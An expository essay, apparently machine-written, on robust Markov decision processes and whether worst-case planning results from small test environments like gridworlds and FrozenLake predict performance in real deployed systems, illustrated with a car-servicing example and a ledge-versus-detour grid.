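# Whether worst-case planning results from small test environments predict performance in complex deployed systems

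## Worst-case planning and three senses of prediction

Worst-case planning, or robust planning, chooses actions when the planner has only an approximate model of the system it acts on. An ordinary planner takes the most likely model and finds the plan that does best under it. A worst-case planner takes a set of plausible models and finds the plan with the best worst-case result across the set. The field has been active since the mid-2000s. Researchers mostly test their methods in small artificial worlds, such as a grid of squares with a start and a goal, where a computer can find the exact answer. They hope to use these methods in larger and much messier settings, such as aircraft control and medical treatment, but how far success on a grid predicts performance there is an open question. The answer depends on what the planner computes and on what "predict" means.

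### An old car as a decision problem

Most of this work is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP as having a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, a reward for each step, a probability of starting in each state, and a table of transition probabilities. The table gives the chance of each possible next state for every pair of current state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

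The owner of an old car faces a problem of this kind every month. Suppose the car is either running or broken, and a month with a running car earns her 10 points. She can have it serviced, which loses her 2 points and, on a generous assumption, rules out a breakdown the following month. Or she can skip the service and risk a breakdown with probability p. If the car breaks down, she loses 20 points and goes a month without it, after which the garage has it running again.

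A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or, more generally, for each history of observations. The owner has two simple ones to compare, "always service" and "always drive on". To compare them she needs one number per policy, and the usual choice is the expected discounted return:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, P is the table of transition probabilities, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the monthly rewards. E is the average over chance outcomes. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point twelve months away counts for about 0.28 of a point today. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is ten months for the car.

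Servicing every month earns 8 points a month, so its return is 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. If she drives on instead, the return V from a running car satisfies V = 10 + 0.9[(1 − p)V + p(−20 + 0.9V)], where p is the monthly chance of a breakdown. Rearranging gives V = (10 − 18p)/(0.1 + 0.09p). The two policies have equal returns when p is just under 8 per cent, and she should drive on if p is lower than that.

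### From one best guess to a set of models

But she doesn't know p. Suppose she has driven unserviced for 60 months and had three breakdowns, so her best guess is 5 per cent. A model built on that single guess is called the nominal model. Chi and colleagues describe the standard way of planning with it as two separate steps. The planner estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs in the data, then solves the resulting MDP as if the estimates were exact. At 5 per cent, driving on returns 87.1 and servicing returns 80, so the nominal planner drives on.

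Three breakdowns are thin evidence, though, and a policy's return can depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way. Grand-Clément points out that a policy that performs well under the estimates may not do so under other models, even close ones. The remedy in robust planning is an uncertainty set, the set of models against which the planner protects itself. One recipe keeps every model whose probabilities lie within some margin of the estimates, with a margin that depends on how much data there is for each transition. For the car, let the set run from 2 to 10 per cent. The planner then solves

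max over policies π of min over models P in the set of R(π, P).

The inner part of the formula gives each policy's worst-case value, which is the average amount the policy earns under the model in the set where that average is lowest. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this value the robust expected return. The outer part selects the policy whose worst-case value is highest.

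| Policy | p = 2% | p = 5% (nominal) | p = 10% | Average of the three | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 94.7 | 87.1 | 75.2 | 85.7 | 75.2 |
| Always service | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The worst-case planner services the car. If the 5 per cent estimate was right, the owner has given up 7.1 points for protection she didn't need, a loss usually called conservatism. The choice also depends on how wide she made the set. If she had stopped at 7 per cent, driving on would have had a worst-case value of 82.2, and the worst-case planner would have driven on, as the nominal planner does.

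"Worst case" here refers to the model in the set that gives the policy its lowest expected return, rather than to the unluckiest outcome. An owner whose true breakdown rate is 10 per cent may still go two years without trouble or break down twice in a season, and the expected return averages over these possibilities. If the true model is in the set, the policy's expected return is at least its worst-case value.

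Researchers often describe the calculation as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then picks the model that gives that policy the worst result. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this game. In the static version the adversary picks one model and keeps it, while in the dynamic version it may pick a new one at every step. Both versions give the same result for the car, since 10 per cent is the worst case every month, but they describe different threats in a system whose behaviour drifts.

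### Average-case training is a different objective

Domain randomisation, a popular alternative, uses the same range of models but trains a policy to perform well on average over many randomly varied simulators. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, define it by a probability distribution over the simulator's physical parameters. The trainer draws a new set of parameters at the start of each episode (one run from start to finish) and looks for the policy with the highest average return over the draws. If the car owner gives the three breakdown rates in the table equal odds, driving on has the higher average return, 85.7 against 80 for the garage. She would therefore drive on, as under nominal planning, even though the average includes the bad model that led the worst-case planner to choose the garage. Zouitine and colleagues state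 that domain randomisation does not optimise the worst case. Its successes on real robots are therefore not direct evidence about planners that do.

The same caution applies when "robust" is used more loosely. An engineer can train a robot's policy in the ordinary way, then shove the robot or add noise to its sensors and record how far the score falls. This test is useful, but the engineer did not consider a worst case when choosing the policy.

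Much of the vocabulary for transfer also comes from work on domain randomisation. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) treats a simulator as a set of MDPs with adjustable parameters such as friction, and defines the sim-to-real gap as the best value attainable in the real system minus the value the transferred policy gets there. This gap is easily confused with the transfer drop, which is a policy's score in the environment where it was made minus its score in the target environment. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses "performance gap" for the absolute value of that drop and "reality gap" for the differences between the environments.

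In the car example, the transfer drop and the sim-to-real gap can differ widely. If the true breakdown rate is 10 per cent, the owner who drove on expected 87.1 and gets 75.2, a transfer drop of 11.9. The best she could have had was 80, so the sim-to-real gap is only 4.8. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the owner who serviced every month gets the 80 she expected, but this is 14.7 below the best she could have had, so a policy can transfer perfectly and still be a poor choice. In practice the drop is much easier to measure, because measuring the gap requires knowing the best attainable value in the real system, which is usually unknown for a complex one.

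### What the small world leaves out

A typical small benchmark is the "windy walk" that Zouitine and colleagues use, a grid on which an agent steps north, south, east or west from a start square to a goal. In worlds like this, the experimenter can list every state and action, and the planner is shown the current state. The world resets after each episode, so any damage the agent does is temporary. Theoretical work on transfer often makes similar assumptions. In the analysis by Fickinger and colleagues, every candidate simulator shares the same states, actions, rewards and starting state, the learner sees the full state, and the real system is itself one of the candidates. That last assumption matters a lot because it guarantees from the start that one of the candidates is correct.

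Deployed systems depart from this in several ways at once. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, contrast the usual simulated environment, with full visibility, no delay and no consequences for bad actions, with real systems that lag, drift and cost money to run. (Reinforcement learning is the training of policies by trial and error.)

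One difference from small test environments is that past use affects how real systems behave. A robot's parts wear, and its battery delivers less voltage under load and as it ages. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries, because their behaviour depends on history. The car owner's model has the same fault, because it gives a car the same chance of breaking down after five hard winters as after none.

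Much of the state is also hidden. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of a recommender system whose operator can't tell whether a user saw the recommendation. Partially observed MDPs (POMDPs) model hidden state, but they are harder to solve and most small benchmarks avoid them. Delay is another problem, since the effect of a treatment may show only hours or months later. *Physical AI* (2026) lists a correct plan carried out at the wrong moment among the symptoms of a mismatch between simulated and real observation. It also describes a mismatch in the objective, where the simulator counts an episode as a success but the same behaviour fails in reality.

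Simulators generally model people as simple agents with preset movements, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, and a policy may learn to exploit habits that no real person has.

The usual uncertainty set deals with only part of this, because it lets the transition probabilities vary but keeps the lists of states and actions fixed. If the owner's teenage son starts borrowing the car and the monthly breakdown rate rises from 5 to 9 per cent, her set already includes the new rate. But it doesn't cover the son selling the car, because no value of p represents a sale.

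### Guarantee, ranking and size

If a worst-case planner does well in a gridworld, someone might try to draw any of three conclusions about a deployed system.

One sense of prediction is that the guarantee still holds, meaning the policy's expected return in the deployed system is at least the worst-case value the planner computed. A hospital or an aviation regulator would care most about this sense, but benchmark scores contribute least to it. The guarantee logically follows if the true model lies in the planner's set of models, and no number of good gridworld runs can show that a hospital's true model lies in the hospital's set.

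The ranking of methods may carry over, so that a planner that outperformed others on the grid also outperforms them in deployment. An engineer choosing between planners may need to know only this. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write about prediction models rather than planners, but their scheme fits well here. In it, a benchmark result supports a wider conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and that conclusion can be about either a model's score or its rank. Extrapolation, their term for applying a result to other problems, requires evidence that performance holds up across related problems and data. A method's rank can hold up across them even when its score does not.

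Finally, a grid result may predict the size of the benefit. If worst-case planning beat nominal planning by some margin on the grid, it should beat it by about as much in the real system. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) gives a similar condition for AI training experiments, where a scaled-down stand-in is externally valid when a change has the same effect in the stand-in as in the target. Anyone deciding whether the protection outweighs its drawbacks needs at least a rough prediction of the benefit's size. The benefit must also be measured in comparable units, which is awkward when grid results are scored in points and hospital results in readmissions.

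The car example shows that the first two senses can differ. The guarantee of 80 holds for every breakdown rate from 2 to 10 per cent, but servicing is the better policy only above about 8 per cent. An invented set of scores shows that all three senses can differ. The scores are true expected returns on a common scale. In this example, the worst-case planner computed a worst-case value of 70 and beat the nominal planner by 12 on the benchmark.

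| Where | Nominal planner | Domain randomisation | Worst-case planner | At least 70? | Same ranking? | Benefit near 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60 | 66 | 72 | yes | – | – |
| System A | 90 | 85 | 74 | yes | no | no (−16) |
| System B | 20 | 22 | 23 | no | yes | no (3) |
| System C | 40 | 58 | 52 | no | no | yes (12) |

System A is benign, and the worst-case planner meets its guarantee there but ranks last. System B is far outside the uncertainty set, and every method performs very badly, but their order stays the same. In system C, the worst-case planner keeps the same lead over the nominal planner, to the nearest point, but domain randomisation overtakes both. This last result is only possible with at least three methods. With two, a benefit near 12 would put the worst-case planner first, so a study that compares it with a single baseline can't find that the size of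 the benefit is preserved but the ranking isn't.

The "yes" for system A means that its return of 74 is compatible with the guarantee, but it doesn't show that A's true model lies in the uncertainty set. A may be well outside the set and score well because it is an easy system. In that case, the next change in its conditions could take the return below 70 without contradicting anything the planner proved. A good score in the field is therefore weaker evidence for the guarantee than it seems, though comparing it with the scores of rival methods may give good evidence about ranking. Robots, hospitals and computer networks each need a separate verdict for each of the three senses of prediction.

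## What worst-case planners do in small discrete environments

The car owner found her worst-case plan by comparing two policies at the ends of one range. Larger problems can have too many policies to compare this way. A grid of 100 squares with four moves from each has about 10⁶⁰ policies, since a policy assigns one move to every square, and each policy has its own worst model. Robust value iteration avoids comparing them all by working out the worst case one square at a time.

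### Robust value iteration, step by step

The planner keeps a number V(s) for every state s, which is its current estimate of the best worst-case return from there. The routine is short:

1. Start with V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For each state and action, search the uncertainty set for the transition probabilities that give the next state the lowest average value.
3. For each state, pick the action that does best against those probabilities, and replace V(s) with the result.
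4. Go back to step 2 until the values stop changing.

Once they stop, V satisfies the robust Bellman equation. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, give it in essentially this form:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor. U(s, a) is the part of the uncertainty set for that state and action. Each P in U(s, a) is a candidate probability distribution over next states, and P(s′) is the probability of landing in s′. The sum over all next states is the expected value of the next state under P. If U(s, a) contains only one distribution, the minimum has no effect and the equation is the ordinary one used in nominal planning.

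Step 2 takes little computation when the planner knows a range for each probability, even though U(s, a) usually holds infinitely many candidates. Buffet and Aberdeen, in *Robust Planning with (L)RTDP*, sort the possible outcomes from worst to best and give each its minimum probability. They then add the remaining probability to the worst outcome until it reaches its maximum, then to the next worst, and so on. For example, if a step ends in a fall with probability 0.02 to 0.10, leaves the agent in place with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and succeeds with probability 0.5 to 0.9, the minimums add up to 0.62. Of the remaining 0.38, the fall takes 0.08, staying in place takes 0.20 and success gets the other 0.10. The worst case is therefore a 0.10 probability of falling, 0.30 of staying in place and 0.60 of succeeding.

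### A short ledge and a long detour

In an example grid, reaching the goal earns a reward of 100 and each step subtracts 1 from the total. A short route along a ledge takes 4 steps, each with probability p of a fall that ends the episode with no further reward. A long route takes 20 safe steps. Every episode ends, so the discount factor γ can be 1. The uncertainty set allows any p from 0.02 to 0.10 on each ledge step.

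The table follows the estimates from sweep to sweep. Ledge square 3 is next to the goal.

| Sweep | Ledge 3 | Ledge 2 | Ledge 1 | Start, by the ledge | Start, by the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 89.0 | 79.1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 89.0 | 79.1 | 70.2 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 79.1 | 70.2 | 62.2 | −4.0 |
| 20 | 89.0 | 79.1 | 70.2 | 62.2 | 80.0 |

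The 89.0 is 0.9 × 100 − 1, because the worst fall probability next to the goal is 0.10. Farther from the goal, the worst case isn't always the highest fall probability. In sweep 2, the planner's estimate for ledge square 2 is still −1, while a fall is worth 0, so staying on the ledge is the worst outcome from ledge square 1, and the minimum is at p = 0.02. In sweep 3, the minimum moves to p = 0.10. Buffet and Aberdeen point out that the worst local model can change like this before the estimates converge.

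From sweep 4 to sweep 19, the planner would take the ledge. The value of the goal takes 20 sweeps to propagate back along the long route, so the planner switches to that route only at sweep 20. A planner stopped earlier would have the wrong plan for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

The ledge is worth 88.4 at p = 0.02 and 62.2 at p = 0.10. The long route is worth 80 at both values, and the better choice switches near p = 0.043. A nominal planner with a best guess of 0.02 takes the ledge, and the worst-case planner takes the long route. The long route scores 8.4 points less than the ledge if the guess is right, and 17.8 points more if the true figure is 0.10. Over many trips, the long route would have the higher average score if p were 0.10 on more than about 32 per cent of them, but the worst-case planner does not take that frequency into account.

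As with the car, the choice depends on where the set ends. The planner takes the long route if the upper end is above 0.043, whether it is 0.05 or 0.50. But a wider set doesn't always produce a more cautious-looking plan. If the set also allows up to a 2 per cent chance of a fall on each of the long route's 20 steps, that route's worst-case value drops to 50.1, and the planner goes back to the ledge.

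### The cost of choosing each worst case separately

Robust value iteration takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This is valid only if the uncertainty set allows the worst transitions to be chosen separately for each pair, an assumption called rectangularity. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) credits this assumption with letting the classical algorithms extend to robust problems. Grand-Clément shows that without it, even computing the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in general.

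A rectangular set can also make the planner too pessimistic. Suppose the planner's owner knows that at most one of the four ledge steps is icy, with a fall probability of 0.10, and that the other three have a fall probability of 0.02. Wherever the ice is, the ledge is worth at least 80.8, slightly more than the long route. A rectangular set can't represent "at most one", so the planner assumes all four steps are icy, values the ledge at 62.2 and takes the long route. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a chess player who prepares for the worst reply in every position, though many of those positions could never occur in the same game.

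Grand-Clément has a small example in which memory matters too. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which always leads to a good state and the other always to a bad one. The set contains two models, one for each way of matching the actions to the states. Without memory, the best the agent can do is toss a coin each time, which returns 2.4 with γ = 0.9. A policy that remembers the first outcome and acts on it returns 4.3. Adding a third model, in which both actions are coin flips, removes this advantage because every policy returns 2.4 under that model.

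Small errors also add up over long paths. Buffet and Aberdeen tested their planner on the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the car's position and speed into a 32 by 32 grid, sampled 1,000 transitions for every state and action, and gave each probability a 95 per cent confidence interval. Even with that much data, the worst-case time to the goal was more than 2.5 times the nominal time. Their two-state example shows the usual trade-off. The robust policy has a cost of 3.33 under every model, while the ordinary one has a cost of 2.90 under the most probable model and 8.90 under the worst.

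### The Mars rover

Derman and colleagues report the best-known kind of failure, in which a robust agent does nothing useful. They began with a seven-state problem in which a safe action gives a reward of 0.14, while risky actions give 1 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The robust policy guards against every possible value of that probability, so it always takes the safe action. They then set the probability to 0.001, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 in turn, and the robust agent's reward was stable but low. If the four phases were equally long, an agent that always took the risk would average 0.45, about three times the reward for the safe action.

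The Mars rover problem is larger, on a 10 by 10 grid. The rover starts somewhere in the top left and has 200 steps to reach the bottom right corner for a high reward. Each step gives a small negative reward, and each step towards the goal carries a probability p of a failure that ends the episode with a penalty. The nominal p is 0.005. Derman and colleagues built the uncertainty set by sampling 15 values of p between 0 and 1. For the robust agent, they used a robust DQN, a neural network that learns worst-case action values from experience instead of computing them exactly.

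The worst-case planner avoided moving towards the goal, so it never failed, but it also never reached the goal, even with p at its nominal value.

The problem is the uncertainty set, not the learning. If the 15 draws were uniform, the largest would average about 0.94. An exact worst-case planner facing a 94 per cent chance of failure per step would also avoid the goal, as long as 200 small step costs add up to less than the penalty. The agent's behaviour was therefore roughly right for the set it was given. Nobody with data would have chosen that set, because at p = 0.94 two safe moves in a row would happen less than half a per cent of the time. At the nominal 0.005, a rover that needs 18 moves to cross the grid succeeds about 91 per cent of the time.

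Another agent had a bonus for exploring what it was unsure of but no protection against bad models. It did well at the nominal p but fell below the motionless robust agent once p passed 0.2. Derman and colleagues' method, DQN-URBE, keeps the fixed set and adds an exploration bonus based on how uncertain the worst-case values are. It earned a high reward at the nominal p, and its reward fell less than the unprotected agent's as p rose. This is good evidence for the bonus but weaker evidence for worst-case planning, since the bonus works by pulling the agent away from the purely worst-case choice.

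Derman and colleagues tried a milder set on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, drawing 15 pole lengths from a normal distribution around the nominal 0.75. The robust agent coped with other lengths but was still too conservative at the nominal one.

### Robust sparse sampling

Shazman and colleagues keep the worst-case objective but change how the planner computes it. Sparse sampling plans only from the current state. For each action, it samples some possible next states from a model, does the same from each of those, and averages the results back up the tree. Robust sparse sampling replaces each average with the worst-case average over all distributions within total variation distance ρ of the model's. The worst case can therefore move up to ρ of the probability from good outcomes to bad ones.

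The first test is FrozenLake, an 8 by 8 grid with holes. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.4 and slips to each side with probability 0.3. The planning model overstates the probability of moving in the intended direction by ρ, but only next to holes, so at ρ = 0.6 the modeled probability there is 1. The scores are average discounted returns over 1,000 runs, with standard errors of 0.007 to 0.011.

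| ρ | Ordinary sparse sampling | Robust sparse sampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.177 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.171 | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 0.109 | 0.145 | 0.036 |
| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.126 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.118 | 0.038 |

The robust planner does better at every ρ tested, though at ρ = 0.1 the difference is well within the noise. In the reported numbers, its lead widens between ρ = 0.1 and 0.2 and then fluctuates without a clear trend, although Shazman and colleagues write that it widens as uncertainty grows. Ordinary sparse sampling with the true model scored 0.249, so at ρ = 0.6 the robust planner recovered slightly more than a fifth of the performance lost to the bad model.

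The planner also had a good deal of help. It was given the exact value of ρ, which put the true model right on the edge of its set. It was also given the squares where its model was wrong, and it used the worst-case calculation only there. Shazman and colleagues list the need to know ρ as a limitation of the method and say ρ is often hard to estimate.

The second test is a CartPole with a narrow hazard zone on either side of the centre, where random noise shakes the pole much harder than the planning model assumes. Over 500 runs per setting, the robust planner's return hardly changed as the noise rose. It did worse than the ordinary planner with the same wrong model at low noise and better at high noise. Its return probably stayed steady because its uncertainty set is so large. By the paper's formula, the assumed and true noise are more than 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 at every level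 tested, so the planner has to allow for almost anything inside the zone, and its best policy is presumably to keep the cart out.

These experiments provide little evidence about the method's formal guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the theorem requires a lookahead of about 230 steps to bring the policy within 0.3 of the best worst-case value. The FrozenLake planner looked 3 steps ahead, and every planner scored below 0.3 there. A longer lookahead is hard to compute because, with four moves and 50 samples per move, a three-step search already ends in eight million sampled states.

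### Breaking ties in favour of better conditions

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* makes the same point with the example of a drone, since the wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy. Several policies may share the best worst-case value but perform differently under less adverse models. From these, the second paper picks one that no other policy dominates, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one.

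In many cases the method only adds a second run of value iteration. The first run finds every action that is optimal in the worst case, and the second chooses among those actions by their best case. If only one policy remains, it is undominated. Otherwise, further checks handle the ties.

The test uses a grid in which every move has two versions. One has a fixed probability p of slipping and staying put, and the other has a slip probability anywhere from q up to p. Both have the same worst case, but the second version can slip less often. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such models, tended to return whichever version came first in the file. It picked the better version in 85 to 90 per cent of states when that version came first, but in only 21 to 23 per cent when it came second. With a second run added, PRISM picked the better version in every state on every grid, up to 10,000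 states. On the largest grid, the extra run added about 5 to 6 seconds to the original time of roughly 50 seconds.

If p is 0.25 and the true slip probability is 0, the better version needs 1 attempt per square instead of 1.33, and it does no worse in the worst case. But the method needs exact ties, and the experimenters built those into the grid. On the ledge, the worst-case values are 62.2 and 80, so the method would still send the agent the long way round and give up 8.4 points when conditions are favorable. It also wouldn't have changed the seven-state agent's choice of the safe 0.14. The paper leaves policies that are nearly worst-case optimal to future work, and most of the avoidable conservatism probably lies there.

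### Tests from the same family as the set

In nearly all of these experiments, the testers disturbed the same quantity that the planner was guarding against.

| Experiment | What the planner guarded against | What the tests varied |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, Derman and colleagues | 15 failure probabilities | The failure probability |
| CartPole, Derman and colleagues | 15 pole lengths | The pole length |
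| FrozenLake, Shazman and colleagues | Up to ρ less control near holes | Exactly ρ less control near holes |
| CartPole, Shazman and colleagues | Model error in the hazard zone | Noise in the hazard zone |

In *Robust online planning with imperfect models*, Rostov and Kaisers (2021) limit the model error to a stated distance, plan for the worst case within that limit, and find that this produces safer behaviour than the non-robust version of their planner.

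Testing a planner on a small problem is a sensible way to check that it computes what it should, because the experimenter can work out the right answer separately. Buffet and Aberdeen did this for their two-state example, and the theoretical costs matched the simulated ones. A planner that fails such a test has a bug or too few samples. Passing is no evidence that the uncertainty set describes any real system well, because the experimenter wrote both the set and the disturbance. None of the tests in the table adds a hazard that the planner's model has no state for.

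These grids are a safer guide to the direction of the trade-off than to its size. Protection repeatedly lowers the score in good conditions and raises it when conditions are bad enough, unless the uncertainty set is so wide that the agent gives up. The size of the trade-off depends on how the grid is drawn. If the long route takes 30 steps instead of 20, it is worth 70 points. Robustness then loses 18.4 points in good conditions and gains 7.8 in bad ones, almost the reverse of the original figures.

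## When a worst-case guarantee carries over to a real system

The worst-case guarantee for a policy π holds whenever the real transition probabilities P* are in the planner's uncertainty set U.

1. The worst-case value of π is the minimum of R(π, P) over every P in U, so it is no higher than R(π, P) for any particular P in U.
2. P* is in U, so the worst-case value is no higher than R(π, P*), the policy's real expected return.

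The argument works for any policy, good or bad, and the number of states plays no part in it. It does need three things to be true:

- The real system has the same states, actions and rewards as the model, and the controller knows which state it is in.
- The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.
- The real transition probabilities are in U.

The assumption about the current state no longer holds if the car wears out, and the assumption about the list of states fails if a son sells the car.

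### Errors just outside the set

If the states, actions and rewards are right but the real probabilities are slightly outside the set, the loss depends on the size of the error and on how far into the future rewards count. A common measure of the error is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states. A distance of e means that e/2 of the probability has moved from some next states to others.

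If every reward is between 0 and 1, no state can be worth less than 0 or more than 1/(1 − γ). Moving e/2 of the probability from the best next state to the worst therefore changes the expected next value by at most e/(2(1 − γ)). Discounting by one step multiplies this by γ. The same error can recur at every step, and the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so for a policy that looks only at the current state the total change is at most

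γe / (2(1 − γ)²).

With e = 0.01, the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, and 49.5 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. Making the horizon ten times as long raises the bound from 4.5 per cent of the maximum to almost half of it.

These figures are upper limits, and the second is well above any loss that can occur. Take a machine that earns 1 per step and, according to the model, never fails. If it in fact has a 0.5 per cent chance per step of stopping for good, the L1 error is 0.01. The machine is then worth 9.57 instead of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 66.9 instead of 100 at γ = 0.99. These losses, 0.43 and 33.1, are the largest that an error of this size can cause, because at least 99.5 per cent of the probability still matches the model at every step.

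Small errors can also change which choice is best. Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, give an example in which going right earns an immediate reward of 1, and going left leads down a long path to a reward with a discounted value of 1.01. The nominal planner goes left. If one step on the path has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the value of going left falls to 0.9999. With 69 such steps, it falls to about 0.50. Li and colleagues attribute this fragility to sparse rewards, since the value of going left depends entirely on one reward at the end.

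A missing state can do more damage than a slightly wrong probability. On the grid with the ledge and the long detour, the worst-case planner took the detour for a guaranteed 80. Suppose the detour is closed 30 per cent of the time and an agent that finds it closed earns nothing. The detour is then worth 0.7 × 80 = 56. As with the sale of the car, no probability in the set represents a closure. The guarantee no longer holds, and the planner's ranking of the routes is also wrong, because the ledge is worth between 62.2 and 88.4 across the fall probabilities in the set. A set that also allowed falls on the detour would have valued it at 50.1, which happens to be low enough to cover the closures.

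### Why planners accept impossible combinations

The shape of an uncertainty set matters as well as its width. Zouitine and colleagues trace robust MDPs to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), and most later work has kept the assumption of rectangularity. By Grand-Clément's test, a set is rectangular by state, or s-rectangular, if it contains every hybrid of any two of its models, with transitions from one model in some states and from the other in the rest. A stricter version, (s,a)-rectangularity, requires the set to also contain hybrids that choose between the two models separately for each state-action pair.

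*Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) illustrates rectangularity with three unknown probabilities. Two belong to actions a and b in the same state, and the third belongs to another state. If each can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9 regardless of the others, the set of possible values is (s,a)-rectangular. If b's probability is always twice a's, the set is only s-rectangular. If the probability in the other state must also equal a's, the set isn't rectangular at all.

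Rectangularity makes planning tractable because it turns the search for the worst case into an ordinary MDP. In each state, the adversary chooses from that state's set of distributions, much as the planner chooses from a set of actions, and its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. The usual step-by-step algorithms for MDPs can therefore find both the planner's best actions and the adversary's worst-case distributions.

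To show what happens without it, Grand-Clément's proof uses an agent that has no choices and earns a reward only in its home state. In the worst model, the agent stays away from home for as long as possible. A constraint links the states by requiring the probabilities of arriving at each one to add up to 1. The return can then reach its lowest conceivable value only if the agent visits every state once before coming home. Deciding whether the worst case is that bad therefore requires deciding whether the permitted moves allow such a tour, which is a famously hard problem.

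Several kinds of set lie between full independence and no restriction.

| Kind of set | What it can link | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Nothing across states or actions | The most pessimism, but the easiest planning |
| s-rectangular | Actions within one state | Harder planning, and the best policy may have to randomise |
| r-rectangular | All transitions, through r shared factors | NP-hard in general |
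| Unrestricted | Anything | NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory |

Randomising is awkward in some settings. Grand-Clément asks how to explain to medical staff that part of a patient's treatment was chosen at random.

In an r-rectangular set, every transition is a known blend of r unknown distributions, much as a few weather patterns might affect every leg of a journey. Such sets are meant to rule out impossible combinations, but Grand-Clément shows that even with one shared factor, evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard. The difficulty disappears if rewards don't depend on the next state, but then the planner gets the same values as it would from the corresponding (s,a)-rectangular set, so the r-rectangular set adds no realism. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) concludes more generally that only (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular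 sets always work with step-by-step planning. Other sets work under special conditions, but they don't assess policies any differently.

Most planners therefore replace a realistic set with a larger rectangular one. Ou and Bi (2024) note in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that rectangular sets have a reputation for being conservative. The two-line proof still works, since the larger set contains the truth whenever the smaller one does. On the ledge where at most one step was icy, the rectangular planner's 62.2 was a valid lower bound on a true value of at least 80.8, but this low bound led the planner to take the other route. A rectangular set thus preserves the guarantee but can distort the ranking of plans and the size of the benefit.

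### Learning a set from data

An engineer rarely knows the right set in advance and has to build it from observations, so the guarantee holds only with some probability. In an exercise for readers, Grand-Clément states that if the set has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the true model, the policy has at least a 95 per cent chance of earning at least its worst-case value. This assumes that the observations come from a system whose probabilities don't change.

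*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses two standard methods, one of which puts an exact confidence interval around each transition probability. The car owner saw three breakdowns in 60 months, so her 95 per cent interval for the monthly chance of a breakdown runs from 1.0 to 13.9 per cent, which is wider than the 2 to 10 per cent she assumed earlier.

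She had only one unknown probability. When a planner has many unknown probabilities, all its intervals must be right at once, so it divides the permitted chance of error among them. If the breakdown rate were one of 400 unknown probabilities, each interval could have only a 0.0125 per cent chance of being wrong. The same three breakdowns in 60 months would then give an interval from 0.1 to 24.6 per cent, and the worst-case value of driving on would fall from 66.6 to 45.6.

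The other recipe draws an L1 ball around each estimated distribution, so that it includes every distribution within a certain L1 distance. If a state and action have a possible next states and the permitted chance of error is δ, the number of visits needed for a radius e is

n = 2[ln(2ᵃ − 2) − ln δ] / e².

The table applies this formula with a radius of 0.1, three possible next states and 95 per cent confidence overall. The middle row has 400 distributions because it describes a grid of 100 squares with four moves from each.

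| Unknown distributions | Visits to each | Visits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 958 | 958 |
| 400 | 2,156 | 862,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,721 | 3.7 billion |

The number of visits to each pair grows slowly, and most of the burden comes from the number of pairs. Real data are also spread unevenly, since the system may enter some states only once a year. For a pair with no data, Schnitzer and colleagues have to allow every possible distribution.

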